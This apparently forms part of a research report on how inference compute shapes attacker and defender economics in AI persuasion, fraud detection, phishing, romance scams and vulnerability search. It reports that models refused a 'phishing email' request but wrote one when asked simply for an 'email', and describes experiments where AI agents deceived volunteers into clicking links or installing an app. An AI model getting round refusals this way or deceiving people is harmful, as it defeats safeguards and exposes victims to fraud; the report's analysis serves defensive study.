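AI can help with fact-checking. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.84. But a correlation does not measure how often the model would reject a true claim or pass a false one. All the messages in the sample also came from GPT-4o, and a propagandist might choose claims that are harder to check.

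People are poor at spotting false claims on their own, so they need help. In the contest with the debaters, whether listeners felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

Even perfect fact-checking would leave most of a chatbot's persuasive effect intact. The most persuasive chatbots in the 2025 experiments moved opinion by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If the claims caused that persuasion, removing the six or seven false ones would reduce the effect by only about two points. A propagandist can also mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

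Defenders can also use persuasive chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, with an average effect somewhat larger than that of their own open conversation. Defenders have the same difficulty as propagandists in getting people to talk, and those who most need the conversation may be the least willing to have it.

When rival campaigns can both afford good models, a lead in inference compute is unlikely to be decisive, because extra compute makes each conversation only slightly more persuasive and the other campaign can buy it too. An advantage in reach could matter more. A close election is the most plausible exception, since a small shift in votes can change who wins. At $74 per vote, 10,000 votes would cost $740,000, of which only about $10,000 would be for inference.

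## Fraud and its detection

A fraudster chooses the victim, the method and the time, and loses little when an attempt fails. A bank has to judge every payment its customers make, usually within a fraction of a second, and nearly all are legitimate. More inference compute therefore helps the bank only if it knows which payments to use it on.

In unauthorised fraud, a criminal pays with someone else's card or account. In authorised fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money.

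### A thousand frauds in a million payments

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, 0.1% of them fraudulent, and the average fraud is $100. That puts $100,000 at stake. A fast automatic detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

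The detector is unlikely to flag any given honest payment, but fraud is so rare that only 8% of the alerts are real.

If a reasoning model then gives payments a second review at $0.05 each, reviewing the alerts costs about $545, while reviewing every payment costs $50,000, half the money at stake. Nearly all of that $50,000 would be spent on unflagged payments, which contain only $10,000 of fraud, so reviewing them would lose money even if the model caught every fraud.

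As with longer reasoning for chatbots, a review is worthwhile only if the expected loss it avoids exceeds its cost. For a payment that the bank would otherwise allow, with probability of fraud p, loss L, chance r that a review stops the fraud, and review cost c, this means

p × r × L > c

Here, a cheap detector has already sorted the payments by p. A flagged payment has about $8 at stake, so a five-cent review is well worth its cost. An unflagged payment has about one cent at stake, and reviewing it could pay only if the amount were above roughly $500.

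If the bank would otherwise block every alert, the second look mainly helps honest customers. A reviewer that is right nine times in ten would release 8,991 honest payments, but also 90 frauds worth $9,000. With the $545 fee included, the review saves money if each wrongly blocked payment costs the bank more than about $1.06. This calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's, which is optimistic if both use the same data.

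Real margins are just as thin. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that card fraud came to 0.057% of card spending in 2025, after banks had stopped most attempts. The expected loss on a £100 payment is therefore 5.7p, and a five-cent review (about 4p) would cost most of what it could save.

### Fast models first, slow models for doubtful cases

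Fraud detection systems usually work as a cascade, in which a model that needs little compute screens every payment and one that needs more reviews the doubtful cases. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested a language model as the reviewer at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The test used 16,140 payments that earlier checks had allowed, including 813 that turned out to be fraudulent. It included all the frauds but only a sample of the honest payments, so the 5% fraud rate is artificial. The model received each payment with up to 15 of the customer's earlier ones and gave it a risk score from 1 to 5.

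| How Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked | Median time | Tokens written | Cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 1.3 seconds | 11 | 1.8 cents |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 47.3 seconds | 2,484 | about 5.5 cents |

The last figure applies the same token prices to the longer answer. Few shoppers would wait 47 seconds at a checkout. Tan and colleagues did not report whether the slow version caught more fraud.

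They moved the long reasoning out of the payment process instead. Once a week, an agent studied frauds that the system had missed and proposed new rules. An ordinary program then tested each rule against past payments with known outcomes. With these rules, the system caught 19 percentage points more of the stolen money while blocking almost the same number of payments. The testing was essential, because when the models wrote their own lessons as unchecked free text, they blocked between 15% and 41% of all payments.

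The advantage over models that use less compute is much less certain. Tan and colleagues compared their system with decision trees that were retrained every month. Decision trees are a standard type of fraud model and answer in under a tenth of a second. When both blocked the same number of payments, the language-model system caught 3.7 percentage points more of the frauds, but the 95% interval runs from −2.8 to +10.4. The lead was 24 points in one week, when a burst of 206 small frauds followed a pattern absent from the trees' training data.

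Without the added rules, the more capable models Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each caught less fraud than an older model from the same company. GPT-5.6 Sol had become more cautious about blocking, which explains part of its drop, but the two Claude models also raised a larger share of false alarms.

A small model that Tan and colleagues trained on past cases performed about as well as the full system. It runs on one rented processor, which costs $34 a day and could handle 1.1 million payments daily, so at full load each payment would cost about 0.003 cents to review. At that price, the bank in the example could afford to review every payment, even if the review caught only one in 300 of the remaining frauds. False alarms would then be the limit, because wrongly flagging 0.1% of the unflagged honest payments would add 989 false alarms while looking for 100 frauds.

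There is some evidence that longer reasoning improves detection. *SAFE-QAQ* (2026) tested systems that listen for fraud in phone calls and reports that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens, the same diminishing return as in hacking exercises. However, the comparison covers different systems, so some of the gain may come from better models. A warning is also less useful if it arrives after the caller has given away a password.

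### Trained on billions of payments

Payment companies report larger gains from training models on their own records. These are the firms' own claims, but one comes from an unusually good test. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the payments company Ant International that examines the current payment, the past activity of the customer, card and device, and the links between accounts. The whole decision must take no more than 250 milliseconds. Analysing the links takes too long for that, so the company does it in advance and looks up the result.

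From June to October 2026, Ant International randomly assigned payments to the new model or to one of two older systems. Each system could intervene in 0.5% of payments. The company reports that losses with the new model, as a share of payments, were 37.9% lower than with its decision trees and 24% lower than with the better of the older systems.

The result for card payments in the last ten weeks is easier to interpret, because before then the systems scored those payments without blocking any. In those weeks, disputed payments that the company had to refund were 26% lower than with the decision trees, after adjusting for dates. The count stopped on 25 October, eleven days after the test ended, so later disputes could change the size of the gain.

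Even the new model missed most fraud at this budget. In the first stage, the 0.5% of card payments it ranked riskiest contained 30% of the frauds, compared with 7% for the decision trees. On a public set of artificial card payments, the riskiest 0.5% contained 83% of the frauds. Tests on artificial data can evidently make a detector look much better than it is.

Data seems to have mattered more than inference compute. One business in Hong Kong had only 732 confirmed frauds for training a model. A model trained first on Ant International's wider payment records, then on a tenth of the Hong Kong examples, placed 28% of the frauds in the 0.5% it rated riskiest. The same design without the earlier training placed only 10% there, even when trained on all the Hong Kong examples.

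Other firms are training on similar volumes. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a Visa model trained and tested on about six billion payments by 30 million cardholders, though Visa had tried it only on past data. According to *CADENCE* (2026), a banking model called PRAGMA, whose uses include fraud detection, was trained on 24 billion events involving 26 million people.

These records give defenders information that a fraudster cannot get with more compute. A fraudster sees the results of their own attempts, but a payment network can see that one device has used forty different cards, even when each purchase looks ordinary to the shop that received it. Banks can see more by sharing information. In 2025, UK Finance's intelligence unit passed 2.8 million compromised card numbers to the banks that had issued them.

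### The fraudster finds out first

A fraudster learns within seconds whether a payment has gone through, but the bank may wait months to learn whether it was fraudulent, because the customer has to notice and complain. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Essien et al., 2026) reports that the dispute signals used by the payments company Stripe can take 120 days or more. In the Coinbase test, the researchers assumed a delay of only two weeks, and even then the burst of small frauds was over before any confirmed case could have entered the training data.

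When a bank blocks a payment, it usually can't find out whether the payment was honest, so a detector that blocks too many payments also removes the evidence of its mistakes. To check, a bank could let through a random 1% of alerts. In the example, that would be about 109 payments, including nine frauds, at a cost of $900. Tan and colleagues avoided this cost by using similar payments that the system had allowed to estimate whether the blocked ones were honest.

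Fraudsters, meanwhile, can find out at almost no cost which attempts get past the detector. Someone with fifty stolen cards can try small purchases, see which ones the bank declines, and change the amounts or shops. If the detector has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the fifty succeeds is 99.5%.

But a successful fraud here is worth only $100, whereas a company can lose all its data in one break-in. With 90% of attempts caught, the average attempt brings in $10, so fraud stops paying once a stolen card and the work of using it cost more than that. Raising the catch rate to 95% halves the fraudster's income. A bank can therefore make fraud unprofitable even if thousands of individual attempts succeed.

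This approach has had some success in Britain, but fraudsters have adapted. UK Finance estimates that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. The average loss per card fraud case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, which UK Finance attributes partly to one-time passcodes. Criminals made up for the smaller sums by committing more fraud. Card fraud cases rose by 11% in 2025 to a record 3.8 million, and total card losses barely changed. Many criminals now get past the passcodes by persuading customers to reveal them.

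### Targeted emails at four cents each

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away passwords and card details. A message tailored to one person works better than a generic one, but it used to take much longer to write.

In 2023, AI was still behind the experts. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on links in emails written by GPT, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people had designed using expert rules. A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for information about each target and then wrote and sent an email. They tested it on 101 people recruited around universities, who expected marketing emails:

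| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for AI alone could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%. The experts also wrote a single message for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. That favours the AI in a comparison of writing skill, but it reflects the real economic difference, since researching and writing one personal email by hand took about 34 minutes and the AI did it for about four cents.

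Heiding and colleagues assumed that only 2.35% of people who click lose money, a figure taken from ordinary online sales, and that each loses $136. Under these assumptions, an AI-written email earns an average of $1.73 (0.54 × 0.0235 × $136) and costs five cents, including a cent for sending it. Using ten times as much compute on each email would add 36 cents, which would pay only if it raised the click rate from 54% to about 65%. An attacker who still has more targets would do better to spend the money on sending more emails.

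Safeguards at the time did little to stop this. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "email".

AI could also recognise the attacks. When asked whether messages were suspicious, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are far too few to measure the false alarm rate. A filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. In an inbox of a thousand emails, ten of them phishing, that filter would raise nearly 150 false alarms and catch at most ten attacks.

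### A week of friendly messages

Other scams rely on long conversations. In romance-baiting, the scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance with the victim before proposing a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one division with about 300 staff, 87% found targets and chatted with them. Senior staff then took over to ask for money.

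The researchers then tested whether AI could do the chatting. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent with software that delayed its replies and added typing errors. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

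The experiment is small, and real scammers are probably more skilled than its human partners, who were university recruits with six hours of training. The volunteers had agreed to talk with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and installing an app is much less risky than sending money. Still, the volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which suggests its constant attention made it better company.

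All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate and polish messages and draft replies. None described a scam that ran without people, and insiders said the main reason was that trafficked workers were cheaper than a model. That may have changed, now that the cheapest open-weight models can process 100 million tokens for little more than a dollar.

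Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations. Each filter flagged at most 19% of them, always because of innocent remarks. Meta's filter flagged only 2%, though it caught 98% of invented tax scams. All three filters examined each message separately, and each message was harmless on its own. A model that read the whole conversation might detect quick intimacy followed by talk of investments, but the researchers did not test one, and it would have to distinguish the scams from a vast number of genuine friendships.

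### When the customer wants to pay

Losses in Britain have been shifting towards scams of this kind. Unauthorised fraud fell by 5% in 2025 to £703 million, while authorised fraud rose by 19% to £576 million. Within authorised fraud, losses fell for most scams that divert a payment meant for someone else, which banks can often catch by checking the recipient's name, but losses from fake sellers, fake investments, romance scams and advance-fee scams rose by 35% to £437 million.

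In a romance or investment scam, the bank sees its real customer using their usual phone to pay the person they meant to pay. The first payments are often small, and the customer tends to ignore warnings. More reasoning about the payment record can't reveal that the recipient is lying. Fraud labels are also least reliable for these scams, because victims may take years to realise what happened. Many losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that began earlier, so the rise in recorded losses doesn't show when AI started to help scammers.

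American figures support the same conclusion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) puts reported losses from internet crime above $20 billion. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of that, compared with $282 million for card and cheque fraud, although people usually report a stolen card to their bank rather than the FBI.

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time that year. Reported losses from these complaints came to $893 million, about 4% of the total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI warns that this figure may be too low, since many victims cannot tell that AI was involved. On the other hand, a complaint that mentions AI doesn't show that the scam would have failed without it.

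Online platforms and phone companies can see earlier stages of a scam than banks can. UK Finance, which represents banks, says that 66% of authorised fraud cases begin online and another 17% through telecoms. But British banks have to reimburse many of the victims, while platforms do not. For a platform that bears none of the loss, L in the rule above is near zero, so it has little financial reason to pay for a review, however cheap compute becomes. UK Finance wants platforms to share the cost. In a trial with one large platform, sharing the banks' intelligence increased detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30%.

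## Who gains more per unit of compute

A lead in compute is decisive only if the rival cannot cancel it by adding compute of its own. This second of the four premises depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much compute a defender needs to cancel a given amount of attacker compute. A simple cost model shows what changes this balance.

### Twenty flaws in a thousand components

Suppose a system has 1,000 components, 20 of which contain a flaw that would let an attacker in. Searching one component costs $100. The attacker needs only one flaw and searches in random order. The 20 flawed components split the other 980 into 21 stretches of equal average length, so the attacker goes through about 47 sound components before reaching a flawed one. With N components and K flaws, the first hit comes on average at search number

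(N + 1) / (K + 1)

In this example, the attacker needs an expected 47.7 searches to find a first flaw, which cost about $4,800. The defender has to keep looking after the first flaw, and searching everything costs $100,000. If the defender finds and fixes 18 of the 20 flaws, the attacker's expected cost rises to about $33,400.

| Flaws left | Attacker's expected cost of finding one | Chance that $5,000 finds one |
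|---|---|---|
| 20 | $4,800 | 65% |
| 10 | $9,100 | 40% |
| 5 | $16,700 | 23% |
| 2 | $33,400 | 10% |
| 1 | $50,100 | 5% |
| 0 | nothing to find | 0% |

The first ten fixes add $4,300 to the attacker's cost, and the last eight add $24,300, so a defender who stops halfway gets little protection for the money.

Against a single attacker, the defender spends about $3.50 for every dollar it adds to the attacker's expected cost. But the same fixes hinder every attacker. If four groups search separately, the fixes add about $114,000 to their combined costs, which is more than the defender paid.

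If 10,000 organisations run the same software and share the bill, the defence costs them $10 each. They could easily afford a second search, which would bring the total to $20 each. If it also caught 90% of the remaining flaws, there would be an 82% chance that no flaw is left (0.99^20). That assumes the second search doesn't tend to miss the same flaws as the first, which is doubtful if the same model does both.

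Shared software also makes each flaw more valuable to an attacker, because one exploit now works on all 10,000 organisations. Even if the search costs $33,400, that is only $3.34 per organisation. This cost would deter an attacker who expected to earn $2 from each organisation, but not one who expected $10.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose flaws are ten times as common, so that 200 of the 1,000 components have one. The attacker then expects to spend about $500 to find a flaw. If the defender again spends $100,000 and fixes 90% of the flaws, 20 remain, and the attacker's cost rises to $4,800. This full search only brings the defender to the starting point of the first example. Raising the attacker's cost to $33,400 would require fixing 99% of the flaws.

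Slow fixes weaken the defence even if the defender searches quickly. If the defender completes its 18 fixes at a steady pace over 180 days, the attacker's expected cost after 90 days is only $8,300. By then half the fixes are done, but they provide only an eighth of the full protection, and the attacker can search throughout the 180 days.

Fixing also has costs that the attacker mostly avoids. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, examined an early AI search of the Firefox browser. Anthropic submitted 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, or one for every 5.1 reports. They assume that an expert needs half an hour to two hours per report and costs $100 to $250 an hour. On those assumptions, checking the reports on 20 real flaws would add between $5,100 and $51,000 to the defender's $100,000. An attacker who needs one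 flaw would check about five reports.

After checking, someone still has to write, test and release each fix without breaking a live system, the constraint Chismon emphasised. Pesoli and colleagues expect the time of software maintainers, many of them unpaid, to become the scarce resource. They also cite VulnCheck's finding that 29% of the 884 flaws first known to have been exploited in 2025 were under attack on or before the day they were publicly listed.

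Now suppose the 10,000 organisations all run different software. Each must pay the full $100,000 for its own search. One that can afford only $10,000 would search 100 components and fix about two flaws, which raises the attacker's expected cost by about $500. But the attacker also has to run a new search for each victim, which costs $4,800 instead of 48 cents. Custom software therefore gives some protection to organisations that are worth less than $4,800 to an attacker, as long as searching stays that expensive.

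The result changes again if the attacker will accept any victim. Suppose 9,000 of these organisations fix 18 flaws each and 1,000 fix nothing. If the attacker can recognise the unprotected ones, its expected cost stays at $4,800, even though the others have spent $900 million. Their spending protects them by sending the attacker elsewhere. If the attacker can't tell which organisations are unprotected and must pick components at random, its expected cost rises to about $26,300, so hiding a weakness has some value.

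In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) says that when attackers choose their targets, organisations buying their own protection are in a zero-sum contest for position. He argues that they therefore spend too much on private defence and too little on sharing signs of attacks. He presents this as an extension of his mathematical model and has not formally proved it.

### Attack first, defence later

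*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), the best-known general analysis, predates capable language models. It examines what happens when both sides increase their investment together. Earlier writers had often treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, $6 million just beats $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that the ratio can change with the level of spending.

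Their model of zero-day discovery makes the same assumptions as the earlier one for few and many flaws. If the attacker finds A of the N flaws and the defender finds D, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side has found everything. With 20 flaws and equal effort, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Flaws the attacker must find to have one the defender missed |
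|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | impossible |

More investment on both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, then helps the defender. At first, most of the flaws the attacker finds are ones the defender has missed. Later, the defender has found so many that few are left for only the attacker to find. Better search tools have the same effect as more investment, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated discovery to favour attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, all else being equal.

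They give four conditions that together produce this pattern. Fully defending a point must stop attacks there, and with enough investment the defender must be able to cover every point. At lower investment, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps. Finally, an attack that fails at every point must fail overall.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because defenders can't fill the sky with interceptors without the interceptors getting in each other's way. Let A be the number of missiles attacking a ship, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits its target, and Q the chance that a missile which gets through hits the ship. With the interceptors divided evenly, the expected number of hits is

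Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides fire ten times as many, D/A stays the same and ten times as many missiles hit the ship.

Filters on emails and payments resemble missile defence more than bug fixing, because each new attempt needs its own check. Suppose one check stops 90% of malicious emails. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get through. If the attacker sends 10,000 and the defender also does ten times as much checking, 1,000 get through. Keeping the number at 100 requires two independent checks on each malicious email, so the defender needs 20 times as much compute to offset a tenfold increase in attacks. Since the defender can't tell in advance which emails are malicious, it must also run these checks on all the honest ones, unless a first screen that uses little compute clears most of them, as in fraud detection.

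### Can defenders ever find everything?

The second half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction requires defenders to find nearly all the flaws. Mozilla thinks this is becoming possible. Its paper *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one version of Firefox, and that a later search with an early version of Mythos led to 271 in another. Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos can't, and no flaw that an elite researcher couldn't have found. It concludes that "The defects are finite" because people designed the software in parts that they could understand.

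Mozilla also argues that making flaws easier to find should help defenders. Attackers have an advantage when people can find flaws that automated tools miss, because attackers can put months of expert work into finding a single flaw. If machines can find everything that experts can, this advantage disappears.

The 271 fixes don't show that few flaws remain, though, because a search would also find many if flaws were very common. Repeated searches with equally good models that found fewer and fewer flaws would be better evidence. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could grow too complex for people to understand, so that new flaws appear faster than tools can find them.

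AI models are harder to cover than browsers. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that repeated testing eventually covers a finite set of N possible attacks, provided each uncovered attack has at least a chance e of discovery in every round, the fixes work, and later changes don't undo them. After t rounds, the chance that any attack still works is at most

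N × (1 − e)^t

If there are 1,000 possible attacks and the defender has a 5% chance of finding each one per round, the chance that any remain unfound after 200 rounds is about 3.5%. This assumes that the set of attacks is fixed and that protections last. But a model that accepts longer inputs or gets new tools is open to new attacks. If the set keeps growing without limit, the defender eventually covers each attack, but some attack still works at every point in time. Further training can also weaken earlier protections.

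*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies spend money on defence, and that an attacker who spends something will beat a defender who spends nothing. Organisations that update their systems slowly may therefore stay in the phase that favours attackers long after browser makers have left it.

### When the best models are expensive to run

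In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, Withers (2025) explains how inference costs could come to favour attackers over defenders. Older security software costs almost nothing to run, so a defender can use it on every machine. But the best AI capabilities increasingly require long, expensive runs. If that continues, the cost of defence will grow with the size of the system, while an attacker can spend heavily on one small part of it.

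The argument depends on two further premises. The first is that extra inference keeps producing results, because otherwise both sides would soon reach the same limit. The second is that large programs contain too many flaws for defenders to find them all, which Withers thinks is true of software as people now write it. Mozilla's claim that defects are finite contradicts the second premise.

Withers presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. In September 2025, he thought AI still tended to favour defenders at the margin, because it works fast, can watch whole networks, and spreads easily among defenders. He says he gave more space to the dangers because of how serious they would be, not necessarily because the evidence for them is stronger.

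The cost argument also assumes that defenders must use the most expensive model everywhere. Withers notes that the price of any given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, even though the newest models stay expensive. In the cost model, suppose an older AI model searches each component for $10 and finds 12 of the 20 flaws. The defender spends $10,000, and an attacker using the best AI model at $100 per component expects to pay about $11,100 instead of $4,800. The defender spends about $1.60 for each dollar it adds to the attacker's cost, less than half as much as in the full search. The defender can then use the best model on the components that handle outside data or protect the most valuable information.

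This makes the cost argument weaker for flaws that older models can find. It remains strong if most of the valuable flaws are ones that only the newest model can find, as appeared to be the case for the OpenBSD flaw in antirez's trials.

### Does the bigger spender win?

Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that defenders must outspend attackers. He expects companies to add a hardening stage after writing and reviewing code, in which agents search for exploits until the budget runs out. He thinks money is the only limit on hardening, unlike writing code, which is limited by human attention.

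In the random-search model, an attacker can find a flaw even when the defender spends more. If the defender spends $10,000 and the attacker $5,000, the attacker finds one 61% of the time, because the two sides have mostly looked in different places.

The result is very different if both sides search in the same order, perhaps because they use the same AI model to rank components by how suspicious they look. A defender who has searched and fixed the first 100 components is safe from an attacker who can afford to search only the first 50. To find a new flaw, the attacker would have to spend $10,000 repeating the defender's search and then about $4,800 more. Each dollar the defender spends therefore adds about a dollar to the attacker's cost, compared with about five cents when the defender spends the same $10,000 searching at random.

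Breunig's rule therefore works best when searches overlap, and Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise found that overlapping discoveries favour the defender. Earlier studies of human researchers found little overlap, but AI may be changing this. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people to treat any bug found with AI as public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* describes maintainers who spend their time sorting duplicate reports and pointing people to fixes made weeks earlier.

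This is good evidence that many AI searches of Linux overlap, but it doesn't show how often. Maintainers notice duplicates only among reported bugs, so they can't see flaws that an attacker with a different model or better supporting software has found and kept secret.

Overlap also makes timing more important. If an attacker can find the same flaw on the same day, the defender has to fix it before the attacker builds an exploit. antirez, who thinks model quality matters more than compute, also expects faster access to new models to help decide the contest. In the cost model, a defender who gets a new AI model 180 days early can complete all 18 fixes before the attacker starts, so the attacker faces an expected cost of $33,400 from the first day. Without the head start, half of the fixes would still be missing after 90 days.

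### Targets that were not worth the trouble

Cheaper attacks can change who gets attacked, even if defence becomes cheaper at the same rate. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most organisations have relied on "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert attack because the few people able to carry one out have more valuable targets. As AI takes over the expert work, attackers can target such companies too.

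Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for an attacker who wants money:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Attackers have therefore preferred popular software, even though its makers protect it better. When exploits become cheaper to develop, programs with few users become worth attacking.

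Suppose that an attack on one company would earn the attacker $2,000 and cost the company the same amount, and that a full search would prevent it. At $100 per component, the attacker's expected cost is $4,800, so the attack is unprofitable. It becomes profitable once the price falls below $42. The company would have to search all 1,000 components, which is worth paying for only below $2. Between those prices, the attack is profitable, but the search would cost the company more than the attack.

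If the company would lose $10,000, five times what the attacker gains, its defence becomes worthwhile at $10 per component. The range of prices at which it is exposed is much narrower but still exists. Cheaper compute again helps the attacker first and the defender later, but here because of what each side can afford rather than which flaws it finds. If 10,000 such companies share the software, a full search is worth paying for even at $100 per component.

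Inference can also raise the profit from each victim. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, for passwords. A language model found over 600, about twice as many as an ordinary scanning tool, and fewer of its results were false. The model's search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool, but the extra expense paid off if a password was worth more than 40 cents. An attacker using a model this way can also tolerate mistakes. If 10% of the attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of its income.

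The argument about small targets is plausible, and the rise in attacks on familiar weaknesses fits it. But there is no good public count of how many small organisations have faced AI-assisted attacks that would once have been too expensive. Irregular, which sells security testing of AI models, gives a reason for optimism, arguing that each layer of defence lowers the return on the attacker's next unit of effort.

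### What defenders can do besides search

Defenders of private software have the source code, which outside attackers usually lack. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents with the source code succeeded about 1.6 times as often. If an attacker without it needs 1.6 times as many attempts, its expected cost in the model rises from $4,800 to about $7,800. Defenders of open-source projects don't have this advantage, but outside defenders can help search the code.

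Defenders can also share what they learn about attacks. A security company that recognises a new kind of attack can send a detection rule to all its customers. *Whetstones* (2026) notes that one rule can protect millions of machines, while attackers must adapt again to each environment. Attackers can easily evade a simple rule, for instance by renaming a program, but imitating the normal behaviour of a particular network is much harder because they have to match many measurements at once.

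Bono's model shows how much sharing could matter. He writes the chance of a breach as

qh / (qh + (1 − q)(1 + d))

where q is the chance before either side uses AI, h is how much AI strengthens the attack, and d is how effective the AI defence is. (This combines several of his terms into d.) If q is 20%, h is 2 and d is 4, the chance of a breach is 9%. If the defender has to divide the same effort among ten systems that share no information, d falls to 0.4 for each, and the chance rises to 26%. With a hundred systems, it is 32%, almost the same as with no AI defence. If a sign of attack on one system fully informs the defence of all the others, the chance stays at 9% however many there are.

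These numbers illustrate the theory and don't measure real sharing. An attack on one company may also look different from an attack on another. Bono adds that the attacker's investment makes the defence less effective, and that this effect is larger when there is more defence to evade.

Detecting intruders after entry works especially well when the defender also fixes flaws. Suppose the defender catches 80% of intrusions before they do damage and fixes the flaw each intruder used. With 20 flaws available, an attacker who tries them all has a 99% chance of getting past the defender at least once (1 − 0.8^20). With only two flaws left, the chance is 36% (1 − 0.8^2). A response that comes too late to prevent a compromise still has some value, since Majumdar and Chavan find that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making one less likely.

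Defenders can also write software in which certain flaws can't occur. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of the memory errors that attackers exploit. If 14 of the 20 flaws in the model were memory errors, rewriting the components containing them would raise the attacker's expected cost to $14,300 without anyone having to find the flaws. But Mozilla, which helped develop Rust, says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code. Rust also doesn't prevent mistakes in an application's own rules.

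Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification. It suits inference compute well, because a model can try many proofs and a proof checker rejects the wrong ones. This gives the defender the kind of reliable feedback that attackers usually have. But the proof covers only what is in the specification, so a program can be provably correct and still let the wrong user delete a file if the specification doesn't forbid it.

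### The balance in each domain

Direct comparisons of attack and defence are rare, and their results conflict. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, extra money usually helped attackers more than investigators, though the advantage was smaller than it appeared from the raw scores. Agents in BountyBench were better at patching known flaws than at exploiting them.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The benchmark recreates real thefts on copies of the blockchain as it was when they happened. The best agents scored 43.7% on exploiting flaws, 37.5% on detecting them and 23.4% on patching them. One agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profit across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case, or less than $500 in total.

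The three scores measure different things, so the gap between 43.7% and 23.4% doesn't mean that attack is almost twice as easy. A patch had to stop the original attack while still allowing legitimate payments, and the researchers could test patches only on upgradeable contracts. The thefts were also public, so models may have remembered some of them. Still, smart contracts are unusually favourable to attackers, who can see at once whether they have taken the money.

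The table shows which side gains more from the next unit of compute at roughly today's spending levels. As in the contest formula, that side may still be losing overall.

| Contest | Who gains more at the margin | Main reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in widely shared software | Defenders, if fixes reach users quickly | One search protects every user | Moderate: large real searches, but the number of remaining flaws is unknown |
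| Finding flaws in little-used or neglected software | Attackers | One flaw is enough, and a full search costs more than the owner can justify | Weak: mainly economic models |
| Breaking into unwatched networks | Attackers | The agent can check each step and retry | Strong in simulations, moderate for real networks |
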